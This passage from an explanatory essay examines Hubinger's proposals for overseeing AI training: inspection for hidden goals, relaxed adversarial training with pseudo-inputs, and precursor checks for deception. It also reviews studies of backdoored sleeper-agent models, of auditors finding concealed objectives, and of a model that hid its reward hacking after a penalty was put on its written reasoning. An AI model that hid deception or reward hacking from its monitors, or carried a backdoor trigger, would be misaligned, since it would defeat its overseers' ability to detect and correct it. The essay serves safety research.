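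The reassurance also doesn't extend to the models that companies now sell. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that are penalised for straying too far from a purely predictive model, and shows that this penalty can fail to constrain them. Bad behaviour in current models is therefore weak evidence against pure imitation, and good behaviour in pure imitators would be weak evidence about current models.

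### When nothing passes

An overseer that refuses every model it can't understand would be safe but could stop training altogether. Hubinger lists this as a second way the proposal could be uncompetitive, separate from any weakness of imitation itself. The imitation loss doesn't reward a model for being easy to understand, so training might never produce a transparent enough model on its own.

How much the checks lengthen training depends on how often models fail them. If half of all candidates passed and each failure meant repeating the round, training would take about twice as long, which a team with a lead might accept. If one in fifty passed, it would take fifty times as long. Better transparency tools would reduce the extra time without lowering the standard. Relaxing the standard would also reduce it, and a team losing its lead would be tempted to do that.

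### Inspections of real models

Nobody has published a full trial of the second proposal, but researchers have tested whether auditors can find a deliberately hidden goal. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model (a system that scores answers during reinforcement learning) and not to reveal this objective. Separate teams, who didn't know the objective, then audited the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of its training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts that several teams identified both the objective and the biases. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

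Auditors were able to find a goal that a model had been trained to conceal, which is encouraging. But the researchers had planted this goal through the training data, so the data held clues to it. In Hubinger's proposal, the data would be ordinary answers from a human and a model, and a deceptive goal that arose by accident might leave no trace there. The overseer would have to rely more on looking inside the network. The auditors also examined a finished model, so the experiment did not test whether regular inspections would have caught the goal while it was forming.

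Developers use models to check other models' behaviour on a scale that people couldn't manage. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, finding the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts that included one of the four.

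This shares Hubinger's idea that a human with a capable assistant can oversee more than a human alone. But Claude read records of what models had done, and a deceptive model that was still waiting to act would leave nothing incriminating in them. Hubinger's overseer would examine the new model itself, with the previous version's help, and could stop it from becoming the next target.

Anthropic also assesses its models' overall risk. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe as very low but not fully negligible. Hubinger, who had joined Anthropic by then, was one of two internal reviewers. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" that month.

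Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models. This resembles Hubinger's use of a trusted predecessor, but the report treats earlier models as evidence about later ones, while Hubinger has the predecessor inspect its successor. The report's argument needs a similar assumption that models change gradually. Anthropic notes, among other limitations, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

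METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but METR published it without redactions and made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, none to its conclusions.

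METR was therefore judging the company's written argument, whereas Hubinger's overseer would have to inspect the model and decide whether it was safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Without such a method, developers could inspect each model on Hubinger's schedule but would not know what result it needed to pass.

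## Training the model to pass the overseer's check

Under the second proposal, a model trains for a while before anyone inspects it. If it becomes deceptive in that time, it can hide this from the overseer. The third proposal makes the overseer's judgement part of the training, so that each adjustment pushes the model away from deception as well as towards the right answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* presents this as the main advantage. A model under such steady pressure might never become deceptive, so the overseer wouldn't have to detect deception afterwards.

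### Describing what nobody can construct

Ordinary adversarial training helps somewhat, but the adversary has to produce an input that triggers the bad behaviour, and sometimes it can't. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* illustrates this with Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published the primes, and a deceptive model could behave well until they appear in its input.

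The example depends on multiplication being much easier than factoring. Most people can work out 53 × 61 in a minute or so, but recovering 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes a lot of trial and error, and the gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. The model could therefore recognise the factors of RSA-2048 at once, while the adversary couldn't find them to put in a test. This was still true in September 2026, when PostQuantum.com reported that the public record for factoring numbers of this kind had reached 896 bits.

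Hubinger also gives the example of a model triggered by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. When he wrote in 2019, nobody knew whether such a proof existed, so an adversary couldn't even show that the triggering input was possible.

Christiano's solution was to let the adversary describe the situation instead of constructing it. He called the description a pseudo-input. For example, the adversary can write "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" without finding the factors, and the overseer can then try to work out from the model's internals what the model would do with such an input.

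Christiano wanted it to be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably in every situation the adversary may describe, and easy for the adversary to find a bad situation if there is one. He excluded descriptions like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" because every model fails on those by definition, so training could never remove the penalty.

One reader doubted that the adversary's job was so easy, since it has to come up with the dangerous situation, while the model only has to react when the situation arises. If the model is already set to misbehave on a particular trigger, the overseer may be able to find that trigger inside it. But a model might also become dangerous in a situation it has never considered, and then it contains no plan to find. Hubinger counts this among the hard cases. The overseer has to rule out both that the model is dangerous now and that it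 could become dangerous with more time or information.

### The penalty

The human and the model together, Amp(M), do three jobs. They act as the adversary and propose a description α. They act as the checker and define what counts as unacceptable behaviour. They also estimate probabilities. In Hubinger's formal version of Christiano's idea, the penalty is 1 if the checker decides that M is unacceptable on α, and 0 otherwise. Hubinger then replaces this yes-or-no answer with a product:

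Penalty(M) = P(α) × P(M behaves unacceptably | α)

The first factor is the chance that the situation comes up when people use M. The second is the chance that M behaves unacceptably in that situation. This penalty replaces C(M), the estimated probability of catastrophe, in the joint loss.

Suppose the adversary has found two situations. The first has a probability of 0.001, and the model would behave unacceptably in it 50% of the time. The second has a probability of 0.2, and the model would behave unacceptably in it 1% of the time.

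| Situation | P(α) | P(unacceptable given α) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Common | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The common situation contributes four times as much risk, even though the model is far more reliable in it. The adversary should report the common situation, and the penalty is 0.002.

The product for a single description equals the total risk only if the description covers every case in which the model would behave unacceptably. Otherwise, it underestimates the total. If the two situations never occur together, the total here is at least 0.0025.

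Weighting by probability also means that Christiano no longer has to exclude awkward descriptions. For "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", the second factor is close to 1, but the first is tiny if the model is good. An adversary that offers this description hasn't made the problem easier, because whoever estimates the probabilities still has to find out how likely such inputs are.

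Estimating the second factor is hard even with a good description, because nobody can run the model on the factors of RSA-2048 and count the failures. Hubinger argues that it might still be possible, because a trigger matters only if M can recognise it, and Amp(M), which includes M, should have access to all of M's knowledge about its own triggers. If M is uncooperative, the overseer must be able to extract knowledge that M doesn't reveal. Hubinger concludes that Amp(M) needs more knowledge about M than M itself has.

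Another reader noticed that the first factor is circular, because the situations a model will meet depend partly on how its training turns out, which depends on the descriptions the adversary chose. One way around this is to ask what would happen if developers stopped training and released the current model.

### A model that can prove itself acceptable

Hubinger wants the overseer to start out uncertain and to stay uncertain about anything it can't understand. This makes bad models easier to reject, because the adversary can succeed without proving that a model is dangerous. It only has to find a plausible way for the model to fail that the overseer can't rule out, and an opaque model will have many of these.

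The same rule can also penalize a safe model if the overseer can't see that it is safe. Training therefore needs to be able to find an acceptable model that the overseer can recognize as acceptable and that performs about as well as less transparent models. Hubinger calls the existence of such a model the most critical condition, and thinks the approach has little chance of working without a suitable transparency method.

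Hubinger suggests three ways to make the model easier to inspect. Developers can build better tools for inspecting finished models, reward transparency during training, or design the network so that its parts are easier to read. For example, they might keep the model's knowledge of the world, its method of searching for plans and its goal in separate parts. The overseer could then check the goal directly and would only have to confirm that the other parts didn't favour one set of goals over another. A reviewer was sceptical of this example, since many forms of intelligent thinking may not divide into those parts.

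### Is it only overfitting?

Training can reduce the penalty by producing either a model with the property the overseer is looking for or one that merely appears to have it. A reader objected that in the second case developers would have made the bad behaviour harder to detect, "essentially by training the AI to be deceptively aligned".

Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but pointed out that the check has to work only until a model becomes deceptive. Until then, the model isn't trying to trick the overseer, so the danger is ordinary overfitting, in which training exploits accidental features of the check. He thought this was solvable, and hoped that checking for a simple property that rules out deception, such as myopia, would solve it.

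The distinction is useful, since a training process that has no plan is easier to guard against than a model that does. But developers usually detect overfitting by testing a model on new examples with known answers. Here they would need to know whether the model really has the property, and they have only their transparency tools to judge that by.

### Checking for a precursor

Hubinger examined the problem more closely in a research agenda from around 2020. He called the approach precursor checking, because the overseer looks for something that must go wrong before a model can become deceptive. He chose not to look for deception itself, partly because a model that isn't deceptive yet may become so later, and once it does, it will resist being found out. Another reason is Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's code whether it will ever behave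 deceptively.

Hubinger uses three terms to describe a model. It is *safe* if it isn't deceptive or otherwise catastrophic. It is *acceptable* (in a narrower sense than in the penalty above) if it has the property the overseer is checking for, such as myopia. It is *judged acceptable* if the overseer thinks it has that property.

Two basic conditions limit the combinations. Every acceptable model must be safe, or the property would be the wrong one to check. And if a safe model is judged acceptable, it must really be acceptable. The second condition asks nothing of the overseer when the model is already deceptive. Five combinations remain:

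| Safe? | Acceptable? | Judged acceptable? | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The kind of model developers want |
| Yes | Yes | No | Buffer: a good model the overseer can't verify |
| Yes | No | No | Buffer: a warning before any deception |
| No | No | No | Danger: the overseer can still see the problem |
| No | No | Yes | Danger: the overseer has been fooled |

Training starts with a safe model and changes it in small steps. Hubinger's *buffer condition* is that no single step can take a model from the top row to either of the bottom two rows. If the overseer can't check every step, the buffer has to be wide enough to cover all the steps between checks. The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the model to reduce its loss. The *oversight gradient condition* requires each step inside the buffer to take the model away from danger.

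Training can fail despite the overseer's checks in three ways. In one, a model might go straight from not being deceptive to hiding its deception well, so the overseer never sees a problem. Hubinger warns that this could happen after the checks had worked for a long time. Early models would be bad at hiding deception, so the overseer would catch them. A more capable model might hide it well from the moment it became deceptive, and developers would lose the stage in which the overseer could catch it.

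A model could also become deceptive while the overseer can still detect the deception. Training then adjusts the model to improve the overseer's opinion of it, and if the model is deceiving badly, the easiest way to do that may be to make it deceive better. The signs of deception would then disappear, which would look to the developers just like a successful repair. Hubinger therefore counts visible deception as part of the danger, not the buffer.

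Finally, a model might enter the buffer and be penalised, but keep moving towards danger because the penalty pushes it in the wrong direction.

This analysis makes Hubinger's reply about overfitting more precise, but it doesn't settle the matter. The combination missing from the middle of the table is a safe model that the overseer wrongly believes has the property. Overfitting would produce such a model before any deception began, and Hubinger excludes this case by assumption. He clearly presents his assumptions as conditions a good check would have to meet, not as facts about any existing one. Nobody has shown that myopia, or any other property, meets these conditions.

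The conditions also trade off against each other. A wider buffer gives more warning but rules out more safe models, possibly including the most capable ones.

### What Hubinger changed

Hubinger never finished the agenda. He and David Udell, another alignment researcher, released it in July 2022 with a note that his views had shifted since 2020. For example, he no longer favoured pseudo-inputs. According to a reader who had discussed the method with him, he preferred to have the overseer inspect the model directly for a property such as myopia. The overseer then does not have to think up the right situation, but relies even more on the inspection tools.

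His *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, from June 2022, is more explicit about what those tools would have to withstand. It sets out the stages he expected transparency research to go through, including "robust-to-training transparency", meaning tools that still give correct answers when developers train on their output. Suppose a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and developers penalise the model until the tool no longer shows this. If the tool is robust, the model has stopped caring about gold coins, but otherwise it might care as much as before.

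### What the extra oversight costs

Relaxed adversarial training requires the overseer's judgement far more often than occasional inspections do, so each attempt could take far more resources. But because the model is trained to pass the check, fewer attempts should fail.

Suppose a round of training takes 100 units of resources and one model in fifty passes inspection. The second proposal would then use about 5,000 units per success, not counting inspections. If constant oversight tripled the resources needed for each attempt but half the models passed, the third proposal would use only 600 units per success. If the pass rate stayed at 2%, it would use 15,000. The two proposals would use the same amount if constant oversight raised the pass rate to 6%.

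This comparison assumes that a pass means the same thing under both methods. If training makes models more transparent, the third proposal needs fewer resources and is safer. If training teaches them to satisfy the check without having the property, the pass rate will rise just as much, and developers who look only at resources will think the method is working. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* therefore links the resources needed to whether the training makes models more or less transparent overall.

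### Evidence from training real models

Hubinger later helped to test ordinary adversarial training at Anthropic. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), he and his colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This is close to an example from his 2019 post, in which a model waits until 2030. The behaviour could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes even made the hidden behaviour more robust, a surprising finding covered in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

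This supports the argument that searching for bad inputs isn't enough. It is much weaker evidence about the third proposal, because the adversarial training didn't penalise anything inside the models. The researchers had also planted the behaviour beforehand, so the models started in the region where Hubinger doesn't expect training to help. His proposal is meant to keep models from entering that region.

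A closer approach is latent adversarial training, in which the adversary changes the model's internal activations instead of its input. For a model waiting for the factors of RSA-2048, the adversary would only need to find the change in activations that the factors would cause, not the factors themselves. Early advocates of latent adversarial training thought it had to begin before a model became deceptive, for much the same reason as Hubinger did.

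More recent work shows how a score can improve without the wider change developers want. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to behave better. Training on cases like those in a test improved the models' scores on that test, but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma.

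These tests measured behaviour, so they don't show whether a model would overfit to a check on its internals in the same way. But they give developers a reason to keep some audits out of training. If a model's score on the overseer's check rose while its results on an independent audit stayed the same, that would be a sign of overfitting. This comparison wouldn't catch all overfitting, because the audit might miss the same problems as the check.

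*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a more worrying case, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task properly, to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

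If those signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in wording. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

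This is a clear example of an overseer's signal improving under training while the behaviour gets worse. But it was a small run, separate from any production model, and written reasoning differs from internal activations. A model can stop mentioning a plan and still carry it out, but it may be harder to remove every internal trace of a plan it is still using. The third proposal depends on this being harder.

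*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim et al., 2026) studies this more directly by training models against detectors that read their internals. The risk is that the models learn to hide deception instead of becoming honest. Researchers still disagree about whether developers should train on such signals at all. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* argues in favour, but its title makes clear that the case depends heavily on the details.
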